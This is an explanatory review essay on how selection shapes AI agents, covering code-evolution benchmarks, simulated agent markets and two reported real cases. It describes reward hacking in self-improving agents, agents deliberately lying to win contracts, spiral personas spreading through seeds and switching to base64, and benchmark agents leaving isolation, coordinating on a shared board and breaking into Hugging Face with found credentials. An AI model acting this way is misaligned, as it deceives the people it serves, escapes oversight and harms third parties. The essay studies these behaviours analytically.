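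Zhang and colleagues used the "Verified" subset of SWE-bench because people had checked that every task was solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the subset's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. A score of 50% is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent programs. Comparisons between versions of the agent are more reliable because all versions were scored on the same tests, but selection on faulty tests can still favour agents that suit the faults.

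Results on other tests suggest that the agents had improved in more general ways. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. It also raised the SWE-bench score of a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well. It had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and when Zhang and colleagues replaced that model with either of two Claude models, the agent beat the original by little more than one point. Most of its improvement seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

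AIDE², a later system from the company Weco AI, guards against some of these problems by keeping its final test hidden. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does machine-learning research, rewrites its own code, and keeps the versions that do best on evaluations hidden from it. In eight days without human help, it found seven successive improvements, including a new way of searching and better methods for managing its memory. On four tests that played no part in the search, the strongest version matched or beat a leading agent designed by people.

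The review *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test) also fell from 55% to 32%. This is encouraging, because more searching only reaches a wrong target sooner, but 32% is still high. The comparison with a human design also doesn't show whether AIDE² needed to build each version on the last. Comparing AIDE² with independent rewrites of the original agent, made with the same computing budget, would test this better.

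### Simple sampling at equal cost

The obvious alternative to these loops is to ask the model for many programs from scratch and keep the best. Suppose a good program needs five separate changes and the evaluator can detect each one. A loop can find them one at a time, while a fresh attempt has to get all five right at once.

| Chance of getting each change right | Average proposals when building on successes | Average complete attempts from scratch |
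|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 32 |
| 80% | About 6 | About 3 |

The loop has a very large advantage with a weak model but is wasted effort with a strong one. It also loses its advantage if the score rises only when all five changes are in place. So a result that is correct for one model and one task may not hold for another.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares purpose-built systems with two simple methods. One samples programs independently from the model and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, then shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully and asks for a new batch. In every setting, at least one of the two matched or beat the purpose-built system on the same budget. Changing the human-defined search space mattered much more than the choice of search method, and after that change, simple and elaborate methods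 found similar improvements.

This is a serious challenge to the elaborate systems but a weaker one to selection, because both simple methods use an evaluator and the second also builds on earlier programs. The paper acknowledges that its baselines are therefore a form of code evolution. Taking the better of two baselines in each setting also gives the simple methods an extra chance to win.

Which method performs best can also depend on the size of the budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40. On another, the usual number of rounds per run was far too high, and the same effort would have achieved more in new runs.

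Researchers usually give each search method the same number of proposals, but an evolutionary proposal can use far more text. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the same team instead measured budgets in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Across 600 recorded runs with equal numbers of proposals, evolution had used about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. On the earlier bell-curve model, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 600 would add nearly 0.6 standard deviations to the best result.

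Most of evolution's lead disappeared once token counts were matched and programs that exploited flaws in the scoring were removed. Evolution then beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same task, it led by 23% to 28%. Repeating the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same split, but results with a third model showed that the size of the lead depends on the model as well as the task.

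A 5% lead may still be valuable. Going from 49 multiplications to 48 is only a 2% improvement, but mathematicians had waited 56 years for it. If independent sampling repeatedly got no lower than 49, a table of percentages would make the two methods look almost equal.

Other evidence suggests that evolution does help. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with and without evolution on two tasks, plotting results against the share of the computing budget used. The version without evolution did worse on both. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving throughout, whereas prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. The study matched the number of proposals but not tokens, so evolution may have had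 a larger token budget, though prompting alone might not have gained much from a larger one.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines what the later rounds of a run achieve. About 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines the same run had deleted, and this share rose over time in 118 of 121 runs. On mathematical tasks, the researchers took a program from the middle of a run and tuned its numerical settings with a standard method. The result often matched or beat the run's final program. Evolution seems to make its most distinctive contribution early, when it changes a program's structure, and then to use many proposals for adjustments that ordinary tuning could make.

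### The Navier–Stokes search

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved the problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's proof, it can, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the example, a shrinking vortex whose speed becomes infinite in finite time under a smooth outside force.

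OpenAI reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once, tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They reached the proof in 88 hours. The system then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lo and Zhao liken the search to evolution because it generated variants, kept the promising ones and passed information to later attempts, though that description would also fit a large human research team with a good plan.

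A Lean proof is strong evidence, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. By 22 September, mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Lo and Zhao still called it a "proposed resolution" in their draft of 20 November. Few people seem to understand the proof yet. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who had suggested problems for AlphaEvolve, told NPR that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans" and so far "doesn't teach us much".

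If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of one agent working continuously. In its account, OpenAI does not say how much of the result came from the model's reasoning, the number of attempts or the sharing. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the search with the same model and computing time but prevent the agents from seeing one another's findings. In another version, agents would receive randomly chosen findings instead of the promising ones. If isolated agents succeeded as often as those that shared findings, sharing and selection between agents would have added little.

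It is also unclear what selected among the variants. FunSearch's evaluator scored every program, but Lean was used only after the agents had reached a solution. During the 88 hours, the agents presumably judged which findings were promising, so the same reasoning may have produced the variants and chosen among them.

The search started partly from human work. The agents could use stored material from the internet, and mathematicians were already close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be solved next. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Even if the denial is entirely true, one successful search cannot show how often the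 method works. FunSearch's record cap set would be a much weaker test of its method if we did not know about the other 136 runs.

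## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

The engineers who built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve wrote an evaluator for the result they wanted. In a market, sellers who lose money drop out and others copy the profitable ones, which may produce a result nobody wanted. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using agents that could not plan for the market they were in.

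### Charging for mistakes or for words

Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The first agents' prompts were reworded versions of a two-sentence prompt about an arithmetic-answering service.

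Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, they also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, they paid no fine for errors but paid one unit for every token they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation". Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model about the payment rule or the results, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

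In a neutral condition without money, two random agents per round were replaced with rewritten copies of other random agents. Each condition had ten runs.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

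By the end, prompts in the accuracy market included lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

An agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the first agents lost an average of 215 units a round. In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer would go bankrupt in the fifth round. The final average of 160 tokens still cost more than the 100 units an answer earned, so the average agent was losing money even after 25 rounds. Anyone who knew the rule could have written a profitable prompt on the first attempt by telling the agent to submit only a number. The experiment shows that selection can adapt agents without any reasoning about the market, but reasoning would have been much faster here.

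### Why accuracy fell when only words had a price

The agents ran without extended thinking, a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering. Any step-by-step multiplication therefore appeared in the output, and in the token market it cost money. A prompt that forbade writing out the steps saved tokens, but the model then had to produce a ten-digit product in one go and usually got it wrong.

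In biology, correlated traits are characteristics that change together because they share a cause. Across the 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so it came from how the model does arithmetic, not from either market. Selection for short answers therefore also increased wrong answers. The same link may explain why answers grew longer in the accuracy market, even though length was not rewarded. However, their final length did not differ significantly from the neutral condition, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute that change to selection.

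The collapse in accuracy resembles reward hacking, but no agent was exploiting a reward it knew about. Selection in this market depended only on the agents' balances. A deliberate optimiser who cared only about profit would have produced the same useless service, but one who also cared about customers could have seen the problem as soon as the answers went wrong.

### What happened without selection

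Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The most likely cause of the neutral condition's rise is the rewriting model. The original prompt was bare, and the model may tend to add advice to work carefully when it varies such a prompt. If so, the variation was guided, even though the model was given no information about the market. This tendency would have helped agents in the accuracy market and hurt them in the token market, where selection would have had to overcome it.

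Other chains of models show similar drift. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models pass texts along a chain with no selection, and found that the texts moved towards attractors. The attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length, and it depended partly on the instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may make it artificially stable. The drift in Pilgrim's neutral condition might also depend on the rewriting instruction, which allowed the model to add or remove sentences and constraints, and which the researchers had adjusted in a pilot.

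The rise in accuracy in the neutral runs was not statistically significant, but the lack of significance is weak evidence that there was no rise. The p-value was 0.039 before correction for the paper's 12 tests and 0.117 after it. Such corrections reduce false alarms but make real effects easier to miss. The test statistic also implies that accuracy fell in at most two of the ten neutral runs. Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out a bias in the rewriting.

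Part of the rise could also have occurred without any change in the prompts, if the problems in the last round happened to be easier than those in the first. All 20 agents in a run faced the same problem in each round, so the comparison between the two rounds rests on ten early problems and ten late ones. The conditions shared the same problems, so comparing them in the last round avoids this difficulty. The accuracy market finished 27 points above the neutral condition, and the token market finished 57 points below it. Both differences were significant, the first only narrowly.

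But the number of rewritings also differed. The accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral condition. Replacing two agents out of 20 adds a tenth of a rewriting to the average prompt each round, so the average neutral prompt had gone through about 2.4 further rewritings by the last round. The average prompt in the accuracy market had gone through about 0.9. If every rewriting adds the same amount, these figures give a rough estimate of how much of the rise came from rewriting alone.

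| | Neutral condition | Accuracy market |
|---|---|---|
| Further rewritings of the average prompt | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Gain expected from rewriting alone | 29 points | 11 points |
| Actual gain | 29 points | 57 points |

By this estimate, guided variation alone explains about a fifth of the rise in the accuracy market, rather than half. The estimate is still rough, because the first rewriting may matter more than the third and selection could only act on the prompts that the rewriting model supplied. The token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, almost the same number as the neutral condition, so its 57-point gap needs no such adjustment.

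A better control would repeat each market run with the same number of replacements in every round, but choose at random which agents go bankrupt and which become parents. Researchers could also test all the evolved prompts, which are public, on one large set of problems. They could then use the results and the recorded parentage in the Price equation to separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting.

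More agents per run would not make up for having only ten runs. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Choosing parents from only five agents concentrates ancestry even when those five succeeded by luck. Once one founder's descendants take over, the outcome depends heavily on what that founder's prompt happened to contain, so 20 agents provide little more evidence than one.

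### Agents that know the rules

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had earlier run a similar experiment in which the agents could reason about the game. Twelve agents each started with ten units. In every round, one member of each pair could give units to the other, which received twice the amount. The group would end up with the most units if every agent gave generously, but each agent could gain by keeping its units and relying on gifts from others. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its previous partner, and how that partner had behaved before.

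The agents were told to maximise their units and that the best-performing half would survive. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and scores, reasoned step by step and wrote its own strategy. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then collapsed. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than how differently the same selection rule affected them. With Claude, cooperation grew in the three runs whose first generation gave away at least 50% on average, and failed in the two that started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold for initial giving, but five runs are too few to establish one.

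It is also unclear how much selection contributed. Survivors became more generous in six generations of the best Claude run and in two of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Rewriting the advice might therefore have made the populations diverge even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they had not ruled this out, and Pilgrim's team added a neutral condition to address it.

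The agents could reason, but they did not always understand what worked. By the tenth generation, one Claude strategy included, alongside rules that had an effect, a rule for giving more in the final 14% of rounds. This rule could have no effect because the agents never knew how many rounds there would be.

Agents may also repeat what they learned in training. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that models shown the payoffs may reproduce a standard cooperative strategy without working it out. In their own simulation of managing a shared resource, agents get no payoff table and have to learn from their harvests and from written accounts of how their peers did. Models still differed in how well they sustained cooperation.

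### Agents that rewrite themselves

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents improved by reflection alone. Two agents competed for a contract, each with a private description of its real abilities. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them based on what they said. Another GPT-4o instance, which could see the private descriptions, counted the false claims. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. No agent went bankrupt or copied a rival, so there was no selection in the population.

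The table averages the results for six models whose instructions did not mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| Turns that contained a falsehood | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The agents misrepresented their abilities from the start, so reflection did not create the deception. It made falsehoods more frequent, but it raised the agents' win rate much more. They may have learned to lie more convincingly or to write better bids. Their recorded reflections suggest that many of the falsehoods were intentional. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns.

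Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once most of the population uses it. A single rewriting without a population can't test that. It is also unclear whether honesty lost. When the researchers steered agents towards honesty, Gemini won every contract. But the audit found more than five false claims per session, more than without steering, so those agents were not a fair test of honest bidding.

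The client never found out whether the winner could do the work, so only apparent quality mattered, as in Singh's account of subjective selection. The experiment left out long-term reputation, a limitation noted in the paper. It is still a useful contrast with the token market, because one round of reflection produced more misleading bids without any selection, whereas the silent calculators arose over many rounds in which no agent reflected.

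### Imitation among 512 users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models do their reasoning before selection began. Three recent models wrote strategies for three games and translated them into computer code. Some prompts asked for selfish strategies and others for strategies that served the group. The code then stayed fixed while 512 simulated users imitated one another's choice of model and attitude.

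In each generation, a user compares payoffs with a random peer and copies the peer's choice with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(π_peer − π_own))),

where π is a payoff scaled from 0 to 1. A user copies a peer who is ahead by 0.1 about 52.5% of the time, and one who is behind by 0.1 about 47.5% of the time. This is a slight preference, but a choice that kept such a lead would grow from 1% to half of the population in about 92 generations. The simulations ran for 2,000.

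In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common pool game, players can harvest a renewable resource with restraint or intensively. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

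| Game | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Without selection, about half of the users would have a collective attitude on average, because random changes switch attitudes equally often in either direction. The low figures for large groups are therefore good evidence of selection within the simulation. Chance helps cooperation survive in small groups. If half of the users are collective, on average one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of collective users by chance.

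These users do not ask why everyone's earnings are falling, and they cannot agree on a rule to stop it. Willis and colleagues present the results as a guide to where imitation leads, not as a prediction of how quickly a real population would get there. The outcomes change with the strength of imitation, but larger groups have a greater risk of poor results at every strength tested.

### Learning a code without inventing it

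Inventing something and learning it may require different abilities. *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied this with pairs of agents that had to treat a fictional alien. One agent could see the symptoms and the other knew the treatments. Each character in their messages used up one second of their time.

With 2,000 characters, the agents wrote in English, and those based on leading proprietary models succeeded in 92.1% of rounds. With 150 characters, they generally failed unless they could also discuss their messages freely between rounds. In these discussions, the agents agreed on codes. One pair used "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone near all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left. Even pairs with codes failed more often than they succeeded. The codes came from deliberate optimisation, since the agents worked out that shorter messages would save time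 and agreed on what each part would mean.

Two weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, stayed close to English and never succeeded with 150 characters. The researchers then replaced one member of an established pair with a newcomer that could read up to ten earlier rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the pair had defined the code. Each extra round of history raised the success rate by about 1.7 percentage points. When Llama joined pairs that used codes developed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate was about ten points lower on average, but it still rose by about one point per round of history, and some pairs did fairly well.

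Llama had therefore learned something from codes it had not managed to invent. Its stronger partner may have helped, because newcomers could ask what a symbol meant. Some codes also stayed close to English. Llama and Qwen succeeded in only 30.8% of rounds even with 2,000 characters, so their failure to invent codes may partly reflect difficulty with the task itself.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues interpret these results as showing the foundations of cumulative cultural evolution. They tested only one handover and had no selection among codes, but the codes differed in ways that selection could act on. The success rate of one GPT-5.4 code rose from 84.8% with its original pair to 97.0% with a newcomer, while that of one Claude Opus 4.7 code fell from 93.9% to 54.5%. The Opus code would spread if teams copied the code that worked best for its inventors, but the GPT code would have the advantage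 if members changed often.

### What small markets leave out

Pilgrim's agents never traded, talked or set prices. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system in which agents earn wealth by contributing to a shared result, and wealthier agents survive longer and supply more new variants. In one run, agents that carried out tasks left more descendants than those that planned them. An agent's earnings may also depend on how close its job is to the final payment, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that planning was worth less.

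The simulated markets also had no customers who could refuse a bad answer. Suppose agents had to pay for both tokens and errors. At the final averages, a careful agent would write 443 tokens and be wrong 6% of the time, while a silent one would write 160 tokens and be wrong 90% of the time. At one unit per token, the careful agent does better only if an error costs more than about 337 units. If the fine were 500 units, customers would have to catch about two-thirds of the errors for the careful agent to come out ahead. They could easily do this for arithmetic, which a calculator can check, but perhaps not for legal or medical advice. Pilgrim and colleagues also distinguish work that people verify from work that they don't, and suggest testing markets that price both traits.

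The experiment also had no owners. A company whose agent lost money would probably read the agent's answers and deliberately change its prompt, and it might replace the model. The experiment used one model and one kind of problem. The paper presents it as an example of how AI agents can evolve, but other researchers dispute that this could happen outside the laboratory. To measure what an owner's reasoning adds, researchers could tell the rewriting model the payment rule in half of the runs. Within each half, they could choose parents by profit in half of the runs and at random in the rest. None of the experiments described here ran all four combinations.

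## Observed cases of personas and plans spreading among AI systems

In the simulated markets, researchers knew which prompt descended from which. Records from outside the laboratory are less complete, but two cases are documented well enough to study. In 2025, perhaps thousands of people helped spread a mystical kind of chatbot persona, and in July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on a company.

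### Spiral personas

Adele Lopez described the first case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. She had wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. She concluded that these cases were part of a broader pattern, usually without psychosis, in which personas preoccupied with spirals, recursion and their own awakening got users to promote them.

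In a typical case, a Reddit user reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had "awakened". The model was usually GPT-4o. By May the user was posting manifestos on behalf of the chatbot's persona, and the two called themselves a "dyad". By July the chatbot was writing nearly all of the user's comments, and some users were pasting messages between chatbots so that their personas could talk to each other. Lopez found four main ways that dyads spread the pattern.

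- **Seeds** are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in a new conversation. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked.
- **Spores** are longer records that define one particular persona, so that a user can restore it later or in another company's model. Most users kept theirs private, but some published them.
- **Communities** on Reddit, Discord and personal websites gave dyads somewhere to share seeds and spores.
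- **Manifestos** were often written so that later models would train on them.

Lopez found that most large models could sustain a persona once it existed, and that the chatbot often suggested moving it to another model. But she thought GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced these personas without prompting. Because users were upset to find other people posting what they took to be their own insights, she also thought the main themes had arisen independently in most cases. If she is right, much of the resemblance between the personas came from GPT-4o itself, just as the rewriting model probably pushed the prompts in Pilgrim's neutral condition towards careful working. Yet in the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed.

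### A sample of people who post

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts, and a few other websites. She avoided using AI in case it interfered with the results. In the discussion that followed, she said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

This is good evidence that the pattern existed but a poor basis for estimates. The search could find only people who posted, so it over-represents personas that encouraged posting. Lopez reported that heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of other heavy ChatGPT users who wrote about it on Reddit. She alone judged which cases were harmful. A response from May 2026, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, disputes two of her claims but praises the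 fieldwork as deeper than anyone else's.

The timing is more reliable because the posts are dated. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sharp rise at the start of April. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, so its release alone cannot explain the rise. She suspected that the cause was an update OpenAI made on 27 March.

### The persona as a symptom

Lopez saw the persona as the agent and the language model as what it ran on. Douglas considered the persona only a symptom of the pattern that people and models copy. In *Persona Parasitology*, he compared this pattern to a virus or a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way.

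We can therefore infer little about a pattern's fitness from its persona's intentions. Suppose two seeds produce equally kind and sincere personas, but the second persona also likes to talk about helping others awaken. One in 20 users of the first seed shares it, compared with one in five users of the second, and each person who shares a seed recruits ten new users. If both start with 100 users, the fifth round of sharing brings about three new users to the first seed and 3,200 to the second. This difference involves no deception, and the second seed would spread just as fast if it ruined its users' lives a month later.

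Douglas applied the same reasoning to distress. A persona that expresses dread of being shut down may move people to act, whether or not it feels anything. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many users grieved, and their campaign brought the model back within days. This fits his account, but it is only one case, and people also protest when companies withdraw products that express no feelings.

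A commenter disagreed with Douglas, arguing that deceptive personas should do better than sincere ones because a persona that knew it was part of a parasite could think about how to spread and pretend to care about its user. That may be true of a capable planner, but Douglas's point still holds because it requires only that a sincere persona can also carry a harmful pattern.

Commenters on Lopez's post also disagreed about what the comparison with parasites leaves out. One imagined an account of Christianity as a strange text that infects people, with no mention of what Christians believe. Such an account would miss why they pass it on. Someone replied that the spread of spiral personas hardly depends on whether their claims to sentience are true. The first commenter agreed but said it does depend on whether people believe those claims. This seems right, since predicting how often people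 will copy a pattern requires some idea of why they copy it. Lopez suggested that many users felt hopeful and important as early participants in a new era.

### Douglas's four predictions

Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it spreads, because a parasite that kills its host too soon doesn't reach the next one. Douglas applied this reasoning to personas.

| How the pattern spreads | How much harm to the user it can afford |
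|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Little, because the user has to keep coming back |
| The user posts about it online | More, because the user only has to keep posting |
| Text that later models train on | A great deal, because the user's part ends once the text is online |
| Messages between AI systems | No limit, because spreading no longer involves the user |

He made four predictions in February 2026, and all must be scored as unknown. That score does not mean that someone looked for the predicted changes and found none.

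Douglas expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, each specialised for one route, platform or audience, and he thought this prediction was the easiest to prove wrong. If the personas still had the same dynamics, imagery and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. If single personas commonly used several routes, the comparison with parasites would be less useful. The projects Lopez saw in 2025 often combined seeds, communities and manifestos. Testing the prediction would require classifying a sample of late-2026 cases in the same way and checking whether such combinations had become rarer. Douglas also warned that strains would take longer to separate if few people were affected. One commenter believed that new cases had stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone. If so, it may never be possible to test the prediction fairly.

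The second prediction was that the pattern's imagery would change while the behaviour that helps it spread remained stable. Personas would go on seeking continuity, advocating rights for AI and spreading seeds, but spirals and alchemical symbols might be replaced. *The AI parasitism* (2026), a blog post from May, is slight evidence against this. Its author claims to match a list of known signs "to a T", including spirals, symbol systems and talk of recursion. But this is only one person's comparison of themselves with a published description.

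Changed imagery would also be easy to miss. Lopez treated alchemical triangles as a good sign that such a persona was present. Suppose half of 200 personas have dropped the old symbols, and a search finds 80% of those that kept them and 10% of the rest. The search will find 80 personas with the symbols and 10 without, so the symbols will seem to have survived in 89% of cases. Douglas also acknowledged that spirals might help the pattern spread, and that Christianity has kept some of its imagery for thousands of years. Stable imagery would therefore count clearly against him only if the symbols didn't affect how well a seed spread. Researchers could test this by replacing the symbols and leaving the rest of the seed unchanged.

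Third, he predicted that if companies or websites suppressed the personas, subtler versions would appear within months. Lopez had already seen two personas agree to converse in base64, an encoding most people can't read at sight. Because this happened in 2025, before the prediction, it is a baseline rather than a confirmation. It also looks planned, since the personas exchanged code for the encoding before switching to it. Douglas proposed checking later evasions for the same signs of reasoning. A proper test would compare personas from before and after a particular filter was introduced. The retirement of GPT-4o doesn't provide that test, because it removed the pattern's main host without filtering anything.

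Finally, Douglas expected more mild cases of harm, a continuing supply of severe ones and fewer in between, though he was especially unsure of this prediction. Public posts could not confirm it, because he describes the mild cases as ones "we never hear about", so severe cases would dominate the record whether or not he was right. Surveys of ordinary users in two different years would be more informative.

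### Training for engagement

One of Douglas's commenters thought evolution was unnecessary to explain any of this. Vaguely spiritual writing is common in the text that models learn from, and some people find it extremely engaging. If a company trains a model to win approval or keep users talking, the model will learn to produce such writing when a conversation is heading that way, and then to steer receptive users towards it. On this view, the seeds, spores and secret codes are decoration that makes the conversations more interesting.

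*The alignment problem is upstream of the model* offers some support. It claims that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that its safety team had flagged as too flattering, and that people who tested this version came back more often. But the essay is a second-hand account, partly drafted by AI. If this is the version released on 28 April, it came out about four weeks after the sharp rise that Lopez observed, so it could have sustained the personas but not started them.

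The commenter's main evidence was that new cases seemed to end with GPT-4o. If seeds could carry the persona to any model, losing one model should have mattered less. But new cases could die out this way even if half of them came from copying. Suppose GPT-4o produces 1,000 personas a month unprompted, and every two cases lead to one more the next month. New cases will settle at 2,000 a month, half of them copies. If GPT-4o then disappears and copying continues at the same rate on other models, there will be 1,000 new cases in the first month, 500 in the second and fewer than 20 by the seventh. Parasites also die out with their hosts, and Douglas had listed the rapid replacement of models as a reason his predictions might fail.

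The fact that seeds work is weak evidence that the personas spread between users through text. Almost any character description will make a chatbot play the character, so a seed that works on ChatGPT 5 shows that text can transmit the persona, but not that many users got it that way. The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for people who never saw a seed or a post about spirals. If training explains everything, spiral personas should have appeared in these people's chats as often as in the chats of similar people who had seen one. OpenAI could in principle check this in its chat logs.

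The engagement account also involves some selection if users' ratings or return visits determined which of the model's habits training strengthened. That selection would have acted on the model's behaviour during training, whereas in Douglas's account it acts on texts that circulate afterwards. Both could have happened if training made GPT-4o inclined to produce spiral personas and users then copied the versions they liked best.

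### The attack on Hugging Face

The second case took days instead of months, and the agents involved left written records of their reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them.

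The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

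Most of the agents were looking for information about ExploitGym's scoring. They had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

### Copying, instruction or reasoning

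The plan to target Hugging Face began with a few agents. On 9 July, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on the site and asked whether anybody had login details. Another agent found some on 10 July, and early the next morning it found a way into the company's systems. A third agent repeated the break-in and posted its method. Participation then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack, and agents had dropped other projects to work on it.

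An AI system working for the investigators then classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
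| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. Taken at face value, they suggest that instruction was a minor cause, because 75 of the 100 joined without mentioning an assignment. The board did have coordinators, and the most active one in the early days sent about 10% of all assignments while it was running. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But it was not a leading coordinator of the attack, and it lost interest when the attack produced nothing it could use.

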